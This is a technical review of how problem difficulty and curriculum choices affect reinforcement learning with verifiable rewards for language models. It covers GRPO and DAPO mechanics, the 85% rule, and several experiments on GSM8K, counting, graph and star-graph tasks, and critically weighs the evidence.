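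Translation needs a relative measure, because an example teaches the model to use a glossary only if the model would have chosen a different term without it. A model that already leaves "pull request" in English learns nothing about using a glossary from that phrase, however rare or technical it is. The judge was closely related to the learner, though not the same model, since the learner's general training data followed the recipe for version 2.0. Liao and Melero checked each example only once, before training. Their labels may go out of date more slowly than success rates, because the training teaches the model to follow a glossary and may barely change the terms it would choose without one.

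## Reinforcement learning on school arithmetic, where difficulty moves

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, found that always choosing problems the learner solves about half the time, with success rates remeasured during training, did no better on GSM8K than training on every problem. Two facts about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suggest this method. Training raises success rates, so earlier measurements go out of date, and the success rate on a problem determines how much the learner can gain from it at that moment.

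### Why GRPO learns most at a 50% success rate

A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the learner's success rate on a problem is *p*, the average reward is also *p*. A right answer is 1 − *p* above that average and a wrong one is *p* below it, so the variance of the reward is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is the variability measure by which Jia and colleagues sorted problems, and it peaks at a success rate of 50%.

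A group of G attempts gives GRPO nothing to compare if all of them succeed, which happens with probability p^G, or if all of them fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^G. If the attempts are independent, the share of groups that teach the learner something is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The table shows this share for groups of eight. The last column gives the average number of groups the learner must generate to get one informative group, which is one divided by the share.

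| Success rate | Informative share | Groups needed for one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 12.9 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a problem that the learner solves 90% of the time is uninformative as often as one it solves 10% of the time. The training-method paper *DRIFT* (2026) treats success rates from 20% to 80% as the reliable range, because at least 83% of groups of eight attempts are informative there. Larger groups widen the range. At a 10% success rate, the share of informative groups rises from 57% with eight attempts to 81% with 16.

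When a group contains both right and wrong answers, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each attempt an "advantage", which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that attempt's probability. If *p* now stands for the share of correct attempts in the group, the advantages are, as Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*,

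correct attempt: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

wrong attempt: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p)).

When four of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. When only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.38.

A lone success gets a large advantage, but this does not give hard problems more influence overall. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the whole group's update is a multiplier times a direction. The direction is the change that favours the average correct attempt over the average wrong one. If *k* of the G attempts are correct, the multiplier is

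√(k(G − k)) / G,

which is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and its multiplier is the square of this one. For groups of eight:

| Correct attempts | GRPO advantage if correct | GRPO advantage if wrong | GRPO multiplier | Dr. GRPO multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
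| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The multipliers for five, six and seven correct attempts are the same as those for three, two and one, respectively. A group with one correct attempt has two-thirds of the multiplier of an evenly split group under GRPO, and less than half under Dr. GRPO.

Bay and Yearick equate the multiplier with the size of the update, but the size also depends on the length of the direction vector, which differs from problem to problem. When only one attempt is correct, the direction depends heavily on that attempt, even if it was a lucky guess. Uninformative groups can still affect the model. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which applies even when every advantage is zero.

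### How DAPO drops uninformative groups

The average success rate on a collection of problems can hide how many groups of attempts are uninformative. If the learner always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, the average is 50% but no group is informative. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports an average success rate of 32.5% on GSM8K, using a model with 9 billion parameters and groups of only two attempts. If every problem had that success rate, 56% of groups would be unanimous (all right or all wrong), but 90% were. *MCPO* (2026) found that success rates cluster near zero and one throughout training, with few problems near 0.5. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

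*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used remedy called dynamic sampling. The learner attempts each problem in a batch 16 times, and the algorithm discards every problem with no correct attempts or 16 correct ones. It then draws more problems until the batch is full of problems with both correct and incorrect attempts, before updating the model. Without this step, the number of useful problems per batch kept falling, because the learner solved more and more problems on all 16 attempts.

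Comparing the attempts in the discarded groups would have taught the learner nothing, so the benefit comes from the problems that replace them. Dynamic sampling does not aim for a 50% success rate. A problem that the learner solves 5% of the time still passes the filter in 56% of groups of 16 attempts. The filter uses the attempts the learner has just made, so it needs no stored difficulty scores, which could go out of date. However, the learner must generate those attempts before the algorithm can discard any.

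Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain GRPO, and it scored 30% on AIME 2024. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. They added the changes one after another, so the results measure the effect of dynamic sampling only when combined with the other four. AIME 2024 has 30 problems. They averaged 32 attempts at each problem, but do not show how much the score would vary between training runs.

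The extra generation can take a lot of compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that the "steps" reported for dynamic sampling usually count only model updates, and that there can be five times as many generation rounds. Yu and colleagues say that total training time barely changed in their system, because most of it was spent waiting for the longest attempts and the model needed fewer updates. In a smaller comparison, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about 75 steps. The paper attributes this to the removal of correct attempts, but DAPO removes whole groups, so the cause is unclear.

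### The 85% rule and other optimal success rates

Researchers looking for the best difficulty often cite a success rate higher than 50%. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) calculated that some learners improve fastest when they get about 85% of their training examples right. Their result applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right.

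Let Δ be the strength of the evidence in an example, so a larger Δ means an easier example. The learner perceives Δ plus random noise from a normal distribution, and makes an error when the noise pushes the total below zero. If β is the learner's precision (one divided by the standard deviation of the noise), its error rate is

ER = F(−βΔ),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. Learning means raising β. A small increase in β lowers the error rate by Δ × φ(βΔ) per unit, where φ is the normal density. To find the difficulty that makes this gain largest, set its derivative with respect to Δ to zero:

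φ(βΔ) × (1 − (βΔ)²) = 0, so βΔ = 1.

The best error rate is therefore F(−1), or 15.87%, whatever the learner's precision. Slightly better precision barely lowers the error rate when the evidence is very weak, because the learner is close to guessing, or when it is very strong, because the learner already makes almost no errors.

Because βΔ must stay at 1, the examples have to get harder as the learner improves. Wilson and colleagues calculate that precision grows with the square root of time if a trainer keeps the error rate constant, but far more slowly if the trainer keeps the difficulty constant. They also trained a small network to sort handwritten digits, adjusting the difficulty to hold its error rate at a chosen level between 5% and 30%. Test accuracy was highest at or near the predicted error rate, and about ten points higher there than at the worst level.

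The 85% figure depends on the kind of noise assumed, and other kinds give a best accuracy of 82% or 75%. Wilson and colleagues also assume that the learner directly reduces its error rate on a two-choice task, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. GRPO instead learns from the contrast between right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which is greatest when there are equal numbers of each. On an arithmetic problem with an open answer, a model that guesses is almost always wrong, so a 50% success rate reflects considerable skill.

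The optimum also varies within reinforcement learning. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues write the average weight of a problem in the update as c(p) × p(1 − p), where c depends on what the developer wants to improve. To raise the success rate of a single attempt, c is 1 and the weight peaks at 50%. To raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, c is k(1 − p)^(k−1), and the weight becomes

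k × p(1 − p)^k,

which peaks at p = 1/(k + 1). That is 33% for two attempts and 11% for eight. In their experiments with models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, pass@100 was highest when the weight peaked at a success rate between 25% and 40%.

### How far difficulty moved during training

Li and colleagues measured how quickly success rates change during training. They took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, and trained a small set of added weights with standard GRPO for one pass through GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. At each of 14 points, from before training to the end, the model attempted a representative fifth of the problems (1,495) 32 times each.

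The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%. The medium band, which Li and colleagues define as success rates from 0.375 to 0.625, held 270 problems at the start. The table shows how many of those were still in it later, and how closely the ranking of all 1,495 problems matched the original ranking:

| Training step | Original medium problems still in the band | Rank correlation with the start |
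|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.52% | 0.93 |
| 500 | 29.63% | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 27.04% | 0.84 |
| 7,473 | 20.74% | 0.81 |

At the end, the band held 160 problems, and only 56 of them had been there at the start. The ranking changed much less. The Rasch model shows how both can happen. If a learner's ability rises by one unit, a problem it solved 50% of the time is now solved 73% of the time, which puts it outside the band, but every problem keeps its rank. A developer could therefore rank problems once and still have a fairly good ranking at the end of training, but would have to measure again to know which problems are now of medium difficulty.

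Some of this turnover is measurement error. With 32 attempts, the measured success rate of a problem with a true rate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.09 (the square root of 0.25/32). If true success rates were spread evenly, about 67% of the problems measured in the medium band would fall in it again in a second test of the unchanged model. That is not much more than the 58.52% that remained at step 100, so much of the early turnover could be noise. By the end of training, only 20.74% remained, a loss too large for noise alone to explain.

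Noise casts more doubt on the finding that problems repeatedly became easier and harder again. Li and colleagues counted a reversal when a problem's success rate moved by at least 0.125 in one direction and then by at least that much in the other. At a true rate of 0.5, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 0.125, so problems whose difficulty hadn't changed would often seem to reverse. At this threshold, 53% of problems had at least one reversal, but only 5% did when the threshold was doubled. Between 81% and 84% of the problems that left a band later returned, but problems near the edge of a band would also do this by chance.

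A developer can respond to drift by choosing new problems or by changing the old ones. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for tasks that have no automatic answer check. A larger model compares two of the learner's responses to a prompt and, if it cannot tell which is better, adds a requirement to the prompt. Training on the revised prompts gave an average score of 52.0 on three tests of following instructions, against 50.5 for the original prompts. Adding requirements to every prompt, whether or not the learner found it easy, worked less well.

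### Five ways to train on the same problems

Li and colleagues responded to drift by choosing new problems. In their main experiment, the learner made eight attempts at each problem, and they compared five conditions:

- Standard GRPO used all the training problems once, without selecting by difficulty.
- The static curriculum also used them all once, but ranked them by the original model's success rate over 32 attempts and put the easiest first. This order never changed.
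- The fixed-medium condition trained only on problems that the current model had just solved three to five times out of eight.
- The staged curriculum moved through five overlapping bands, starting with problems the current model solved five to seven times out of eight. The next bands were four to six, three to five and two to four. The fourth condition is the model's score at the end of the two-to-four band.
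- The last condition is the score of the same model after 100 more updates in the hardest band, with one to three correct attempts.

To decide when to move to a harder band, Li and colleagues set aside 128 problems for each band. Every 50 updates, they tested the model on the current band's set, with eight attempts at each problem. If two tests in a row showed no clear improvement, they went back to the best saved model and started the next band from there.

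The untrained model scored 0.6141 on GSM8K's test problems. They ran each condition with three random seeds:

| Condition | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.6459 | 0.6414 | 0.6459 | 0.6444 |
| Static curriculum | 0.6535 | 0.6497 | 0.6535 | 0.6522 |
| Fixed medium | 0.6459 | 0.6422 | 0.6467 | 0.6449 |
| Staged, end of fourth band | 0.6558 | 0.6535 | 0.6679 | 0.6591 |
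| Staged, 100 updates into fifth band | 0.6353 | 0.6404 | 0.6458 | 0.6405 |

Training only on medium problems gave almost the same accuracy as training on all the problems. The staged curriculum beat both with every seed, but lost its advantage in the hardest band. Li and colleagues conclude that a developer should move past medium difficulty, but not too far.

### How strong the comparison is

For the first three conditions, Li and colleagues looked back over each run and reported its best test score. This gave those conditions an advantage, because test scores go up and down during training and the best of many is partly luck. They chose the staged model at the end of the fourth band, without looking at test scores, and it still scored higher. Using the last recorded scores for the three fixed-medium runs (0.6247, 0.6338 and 0.6328) would lower their average from 0.6449 to 0.6304.

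The same difference makes the fifth band's score look worse than it should, because that score comes from a set point in training, while the fixed-medium score is the best of 14 to 21 tests. The model in the hardest band scored 0.6405, which was still higher than the fixed-medium runs' final scores.

The drop from 0.6591 to 0.6405 also doesn't clearly show that the hardest band was too hard, because the model may have been getting worse from further training of any kind. Before moving to that band, Li and colleagues trained for 100 extra updates in the fourth band to check for further improvement. Accuracy on the problems they had set aside for the fourth band fell from 0.6436 to 0.5515 with seed 1 and from 0.6807 to 0.5566 with seed 3, but barely changed with seed 2. To separate the two explanations, they would need the test scores of models that stayed in the fourth band for the same number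 of updates.

The evidence that the fourth band helped is better, but the cause of the improvement is uncertain. The staged curriculum began with easier problems, which the fixed-medium runs never used, so either the easy start or the harder finish could be responsible. The detailed results for seed 1 favour the harder finish. The staged model scored 0.6399 after the third band, below the best fixed-medium score, then rose to 0.6558 in the fourth. A run that trained on the fourth band from the beginning would have tested this more directly.

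The medium band and the harder one after it are also very similar. The medium band includes problems with three to five correct attempts out of eight, and the harder band includes those with two to four. Eight attempts are too few to separate such bands well. A problem with a true success rate of 25% has a 61% chance of qualifying for the harder band and a 32% chance of qualifying as medium. The experiment therefore tests a small shift in the mixture of problems.

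The staged curriculum's lead over the static curriculum is weaker still. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the gaps for the three seeds are 3, 5 and 19 problems. With this many test problems, a score near 65% has a standard error of 1.3 points. Comparisons between conditions are more precise than that because they use the same test problems, but three seeds give only a rough idea of how much runs vary. All the results also come from one small model and one collection.

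The reward may have put the two conditions without a difficulty filter at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues added a small bonus for answers between 60 and 650 tokens long. If all eight answers to a problem are right but one is too long, GRPO divides the small difference in reward by a proportionally small standard deviation. The long answer then gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer among seven right ones. Standard GRPO and the static curriculum could therefore use some updates to train answer length, while the filtered conditions skipped such problems. This may explain part of the staged curriculum's lead over those two conditions, but not its lead over the fixed-medium runs, which also skipped these problems.

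The selection methods also need more attempts than standard GRPO, which takes about 60,000 for a full pass. The static curriculum needs about 239,000 attempts to rank the problems before training starts. For seed 1, the tests that controlled the staged curriculum took about 30,000 attempts, and the learner also had to attempt problems that were outside the current band. Li and colleagues do not report the number of these additional attempts, so their results cannot show which method is best for a fixed amount of computation.

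### Signal per step and final accuracy

The largest training signal per step does not necessarily produce the best final model. If the three counts in each band are equally common, the average GRPO multiplier is 0.49 in the medium band, 0.47 in the fourth and 0.42 in the hardest. The fixed-medium runs therefore had the largest multiplier, but their best scores were lower than the staged curriculum's scores at the end of the fourth band.

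The static curriculum scored higher than the fixed-medium condition with all three seeds, even though some of its problems were very easy for the model and its difficulty scores went out of date. After 1,000 steps, the model's average success rate on the next 500 problems was 98%, so at most about 15% of groups of eight answers could have contained a wrong one. After 5,500 steps, the average success rate on the next 500 problems was 40% according to the original scores, but the current model solved them 56% of the time.

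The multiplier measures how strongly a group changes the model, not whether that change helps with other problems. A learner can get a strong signal from a problem it already solves half the time and still learn little that carries over to the test problems it fails. This might explain why slightly harder problems helped, but Li and colleagues do not break down their test results by difficulty, so they cannot confirm it.

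Other experiments show that aiming for a 50% success rate can at least speed up training. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing where the learner starts. If the learner solves a problem only once or twice in eight attempts, it tries again from partway through a successful attempt, and if it solves the problem six or seven times, it tries again from partway through a failed one. On mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached ordinary GRPO's best training score in 110 steps instead of 211. When the model got help only with the hard problems, reaching that score took 186 steps.

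Zhu and colleagues did not test whether 50% is the best target, because they compared their method with ordinary training and not with a target of 30% or 70%. They call 50% a target for the training signal and "not a global curriculum optimum".

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) appears to support training on medium problems more directly. It covers two Qwen mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on easy, medium or hard problems. Of the three levels, medium problems gave the largest gains, and hard problems, which the model had failed in all eight attempts, gave the smallest. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full collection.

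However, "medium" in that experiment meant everything between the easy and hard groups, a much wider range than three to five correct attempts out of eight. That range includes most of the problems in the staged curriculum, including those in its fourth band. The result supports leaving out problems the learner almost never solves, but it does not show that training should concentrate on problems the learner solves half the time.

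## Easy sets against mixed sets of a hundred counting problems

Li and colleagues could choose from more than 7,000 arithmetic problems. A developer with only a hundred has a simpler choice between making them all easy and spreading them over several difficulty levels. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), most of them at the data company Snorkel AI, compared the two in *Learning from Less* and concluded that a mixed set can be up to five times as sample-efficient as an easy one. Later that year, Chaudhry (2026) repeated part of the experiment in *Is It RL or Data?*, measuring difficulty on the learner itself, and found a smaller and less certain advantage.

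### Difficulty graded by ten models

Bauer and colleagues wrote programs that generate problems with their answers. In a counting problem, the solver filters or transforms a range of whole numbers and gives a single number as the answer. For example, the solver might have to keep the even numbers from 1 to 100, then keep those divisible by 3, and count what is left (16). Graph problems are about networks, such as finding the largest set of points with no links between them. Spatial problems describe objects moving and turning on a grid, and the solver works out where one of them ends up or which way it faces.

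Ten models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Qwen families each attempted every problem once. A problem counted as easy if at least seven models solved it, medium if four to six did, and hard if three or fewer did.

The learner was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. For each kind of problem, Bauer and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 100, 200 or 500 easy problems, and on sets of the same sizes drawn about equally from the three levels. The test sets also covered all three levels, with 500 problems for graphs and 200 for each of the other tasks. The table shows test accuracy in percent:

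| Task | Training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting | Mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs | Easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs | Mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Space | Easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Space | Mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

### The claim of five times the efficiency

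The claim comes from the counting task, where 100 mixed problems and 500 easy ones both led to 44.2% accuracy. The mixed set needed fewer problems but the same amount of computation, because every counting run lasted 300 training steps. A model trained on 500 problems therefore practised each one a fifth as much as a model trained on 100. Bauer and colleagues suggest this is why accuracy fell as the mixed sets grew, since the model trained on 500 mixed problems was still improving at the last step.

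The model may not have seen all 500 problems. Chaudhry points out that Bauer and colleagues give a batch size of eight without saying whether that means eight problems or eight attempts. If it means attempts, each step covers one problem, and a run of 300 steps covers at most 300 of the 500.

The ratio of five is also very uncertain. On 200 test problems, an accuracy near 44% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 40.0% from 200 easy problems is not clearly lower than the 44.2% from 100 mixed ones. If those two results are equal, the ratio is two. The paper's text gives accuracies of 50.0%, 50.5% and 40.0% for the three mixed counting runs, but its table gives 44.2%, 43.4% and 35.5%. The text has no matching figures for the easy runs, so the exact tie depends on the table. The two tied runs do have similar average test rewards, 0.478 and 0.461.

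Across the three tasks, the mixed set beat the easy set of the same size in only four of nine comparisons. The largest gap by far was 22.3 points, with 100 counting problems, where training on easy problems left the model worse than before. In the other eight comparisons, mixed sets scored 0.7 points lower on average. Most of the apparent advantage therefore comes from one bad run, and Bauer and colleagues ran each setting only once. In their conference slides, they call the findings hypothesis-generating.

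### The run that collapsed

During the bad run, the average reward on held-out easy problems rose to 0.89 at step 150, then fell to 0.59 by step 300. The model got worse at the kind of problem it was practising, so the cause was not a failure to transfer skills from easy problems to hard ones. In the same period the gradient, the raw correction computed at each step, spiked to more than 850 times its baseline size. The test used the final model, and a copy saved at step 150 might have scored much higher.

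The run on 100 mixed problems stayed stable, and Bauer and colleagues suggest that variety in difficulty can stabilize training when a set is small. The reward is another possible explanation. Besides correctness, it included a bonus of up to 0.1 for the answer's format and a penalty of 0.1 for each reasoning step beyond the fifth, up to 0.3. When every attempt in a group is right, GRPO magnifies small differences in these extra terms, as it could with Li and colleagues' length bonus. An easy set produces many such groups, so late in the run the model may have been learning to write shorter or tidier answers rather than correct ones. Bauer and colleagues did not test this. Chaudhry dropped both extra terms, and none of three runs on 100 easy problems collapsed, though other parts of the set-up also differed.

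### Long answers in the graph task

On graphs, the easy sets did better at all three sizes, by 0.2 to 4.2 points. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The graphs in the mixed sets were larger, averaging 14.9 nodes compared with 12.6, and needed longer answers. In training, 67% to 73% of attempts on the mixed sets produced no answer the program could read, compared with 59% to 65% on the easy sets. The reward penalized attempts that hit the token limit, even if their reasoning was sound up to that point.

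The token limit therefore affects how hard a problem is for a learner. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) raised the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the share of problems it failed in all eight attempts fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. When they kept the limit fixed and replaced the smaller GPT-5-nano with gpt-oss-120b, 32.3% of 15,470 problems moved between three groups: never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. So a panel's grades can be a poor guide to which problems will help a particular learner. A model with 4 billion parameters may never solve a problem that three of ten large models solve, and it would then learn nothing from that problem under GRPO.

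### The counting task graded by the learner

Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the version of the model not yet trained to follow instructions. The model attempted each of 6,000 new counting problems eight times. A problem was easy if at least six attempts were right, medium if two to five were, and hard if at most one was. In one hard problem, the model had to take the numbers from 3 to 51, keep those that are even and divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result, and find the median, using the lower of the two middle values. The answer is 652.

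Eight attempts give only rough grades, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied this with a smaller Qwen model and competition mathematics. They estimate that if a developer twice used eight attempts per problem to pick out the hardest problems for the same model, only 63% of the problems picked at least once would be picked both times. Raising that to 80% would take about 40 attempts per problem. Such errors may matter less for training than for labelling individual problems. When they trained models with two selection rules that discarded 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal, final accuracy differed by less than a point, although the experiment was too small to measure such a difference reliably. Chaudhry's all-easy and mixed sets differ far more than misgraded borderline problems could explain.

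Errors in checking answers can also distort the difficulty grades. Chaudhry's first checker accepted an answer only if it was on a line in an exact format, so it marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong. It graded 2,843 problems as hard, but the model had solved 678 of them in a format the checker rejected. Chaudhry replaced the checker before training began.

The easy training set had 100 problems, and the mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard ones. Chaudhry trained three models on each set, with different random seeds. Training rewarded only correctness and had a limit of 4,352 tokens. The main test had 100 problems from each level. Another 200 test problems used wider ranges of numbers and more steps than any in training.

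Before training, Chaudhry registered predictions and a rule for judging the results. A difference would count only if it was more than twice the standard deviation across seeds on the main test and went in the same direction on the longer problems.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

To test whether mixed sets help only in reinforcement learning, Chaudhry also compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). In RFT, a model attempts each problem many times, a program discards the wrong attempts, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem and kept the correct ones that used different calculations. Adding these to the original solutions raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter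 LLaMA model from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model did not improve, and its correct solutions were much less varied.

In Chaudhry's version, the untrained model attempted each problem 192 times, for a total of 19,200 attempts per set of 100 problems, the same number as GRPO used. RFT trains only on correct attempts, so the problems that the model solves most often supply most of the training data. Hard problems made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 training solutions, or 7%. A set with an even mix of easy, medium and hard problems can therefore produce training data that comes mostly from the easy ones.

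The table shows average accuracy in percent over three seeds. The last row is for the 73 problems in the mixed set that the untrained model had solved between one and seven times out of eight:

| Training set | GRPO, all test problems | GRPO, hard test problems | RFT, all test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 29.0 | 67.3 |
| Easy | 74.3 | 40.7 | 65.9 |
| Mixed | 78.8 | 58.0 | 69.6 |
| Informative part of the mixed set | 77.8 | 52.7 | 66.9 |

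GRPO beat RFT on every training set, by 8 to 11 points. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on correct attempts came close to GRPO, but in that study the model kept making new attempts as it improved. Chaudhry also ran three rounds of RFT on the informative problems, with the updated model making new attempts before the second and third rounds. Accuracy on the main test was 3.2 points higher than after a single round.

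### How much the mixed set helped

With GRPO, the models trained on the mixed set scored on average 4.4 points higher than those trained on the easy set, short of the 5.6 that Chaudhry's rule required. The easy-trained models varied widely, scoring 77.7%, 70.0% and 75.3%, while the mixed-trained models scored 78.7%, 79.3% and 78.3%. On the longer problems, the mixed-trained models scored 3.0 points lower, which also fails the rule. However, the token limit cut off 47.5% of their answers and 26.2% of the easy-trained models', so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that test.

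With RFT, the mixed set's 3.7-point advantage met the rule, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. After a search for good settings, Chaudhry trained on the easy set for eight passes and the mixed set for four, so the two runs differ in more than their data. Testing the same model on a different computer also changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

The difference is much clearer on hard problems. GRPO on easy problems alone raised accuracy on hard ones from 29.0% to 40.7%, so the practice did carry over, but the mixed set raised it to 58.0%. On the easy and medium test problems together, the averages imply about 91% for the easy-trained models and 89% for the mixed-trained ones. The mixed set's whole advantage therefore comes from the hard third of the test. If hard problems had made up less than about a tenth of the test, the easy-trained models would have had the higher overall accuracy.

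Given 64 attempts at each of the first 100 of these hard test problems, the untrained model solved 98% of them at least once, and GRPO did not raise that figure. GRPO instead made the model more reliable on problems that it already solved occasionally. The untrained model's 29.0% may look high for problems that it solved at most once in eight grading attempts. Those attempts chose each token partly at random, as GRPO does in training, while the test always used the most probable token, which worked better for this model.

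### Removing uninformative problems in advance

GRPO gets no training signal from groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong, so it in effect filters its own data. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) proposed that this filtering explains why reinforcement learning often generalizes better to new kinds of data than supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models to name the objects in photographs and tested them on artistic versions of the same kinds of object. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 14.1 points on the artistic versions after training on photographs it had failed in all eight attempts, but gained 1.4 points after training on photographs with mixed results.

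Chaudhry therefore predicted that training RFT on only the 73 informative problems would close most of its gap with GRPO. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on those problems than on the full mixed set, a difference not much larger than the variation between computers. GRPO scored 1.0 point lower, too small a difference to be meaningful.

The growing share of uniform groups during training helps explain why filtering did not help GRPO. On the full mixed set, 26% to 29% of groups were uniform in the first 25 steps, close to the share of problems that the filter removed, but 61% to 70% were uniform in the last 25 steps. With eight groups per step, the number of informative groups fell from about six per step to about three. Most of the newly uniform groups presumably came from problems that the model had learned to solve every time. A filter applied once before training cannot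 remove those, whereas DAPO's dynamic sampling discards uniform groups as they arise.

The filter also removed problems that could have become useful. Of the 27 problems it dropped, the model had solved seven in all eight attempts and 20 in none. But in the 192 attempts made for RFT, the model solved all but five of the hundred problems at least once, so it could solve at least 15 of those 20. As the model improved, it could begin to learn from them through GRPO. This fits the higher accuracy on hard problems with the full set (58.0%, compared with 52.7% with the filtered set), though a gap that size could also be chance.

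Filtering in advance helps more when most of the data is uninformative. Lu, Kumar and colleagues used 78,000 mathematics problems, of which about 88% gave the same result on every attempt, mostly because gpt-oss-120b always solved them. Training on the full mixture raised the model's average on eight mathematics tests by 1.1 points, while the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8. Their runs lasted about one pass through the data, so the model had only one chance to learn from each problem. Chaudhry's runs covered the mixed set 24 times, so problems that were uninformative at first could become useful on later passes.

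### A mixture or just harder problems

Both experiments compare an all-easy set with an even mixture, so the mixed set has harder problems and also covers a wider range. Neither experiment included a set of only medium or only hard problems. The only mixture with other proportions was Chaudhry's informative set, which had 26 easy, 33 medium and 14 hard problems and was also smaller. Chaudhry's results are fairly good evidence that replacing two-thirds of an easy set with harder problems improves accuracy on hard ones, at least for this model and task. They do not show that the remaining easy problems contributed anything. The mixed sets also had the same proportions as the tests, which gave them an advantage like the one hard training data had on the hard-only tests in fluid simulation.

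A researcher could separate these explanations by training one model on a hundred medium problems, another on a hundred hard ones and a third on a hundred mixed ones, then testing each model on every level. In the closest existing comparison, from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, medium problems worked best, especially in combination with easy ones. Another experiment in that paper started with problems that the untrained model solved at least once in two attempts, then added those it solved at least once in four or in eight. Accuracy nearly always rose as these harder problems were added, but each wider set also contained more problems, so the extra difficulty may not be the reason.

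## Adding easier problems to a task the model never solves

Chaudhry's learner could solve nearly every training problem at least occasionally, so GRPO had some successes to reinforce. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task that their model never solved at first. The model learned the task only after they added easier versions to the training set.

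### Searching a star-shaped graph

A star graph has a central point and several branches, each a single line of points. The model receives the connections as a list of number pairs and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of one branch. One example lists the pairs 81,252; 97,124; 285,182; 97,285; 97,81 and 124,199, and asks for the path from 97 to 252. Drawn out, the graph looks like this:

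```
97 — 124 — 199
97 — 285 — 182
97 —  81 — 252
```

The answer is 97, 81, 252. This is a 3×3 graph, with three branches and three points on each path, counting the centre. The hard task used 10×10 graphs, which have 90 connections. Working backwards from the destination requires no choices, because each point leads to only one other point on the way to the centre. A model that starts at the centre has to pick from ten branches and keep track of which ones it has tried.

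The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, made five attempts at each problem and earned a reward only for the exact path. Before training, it solved about 20% of 3×3 graphs. It learned to solve 3×3 and 5×5 graphs when trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, but never earned a reward when trained only on 10×10 graphs.

### Three other methods that failed

Prakash and Buvanesh also tried three methods designed to learn more from each attempt, but none produced a model that could solve 10×10 graphs. All three worked on 3×3 graphs, so a basic programming error is unlikely to explain the failure.

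VinePPO gives credit to individual steps. It has the model finish its solution several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and rewards the step if the completions from after it succeed more often. On 10×10 graphs all of these completions failed, so no step earned credit.

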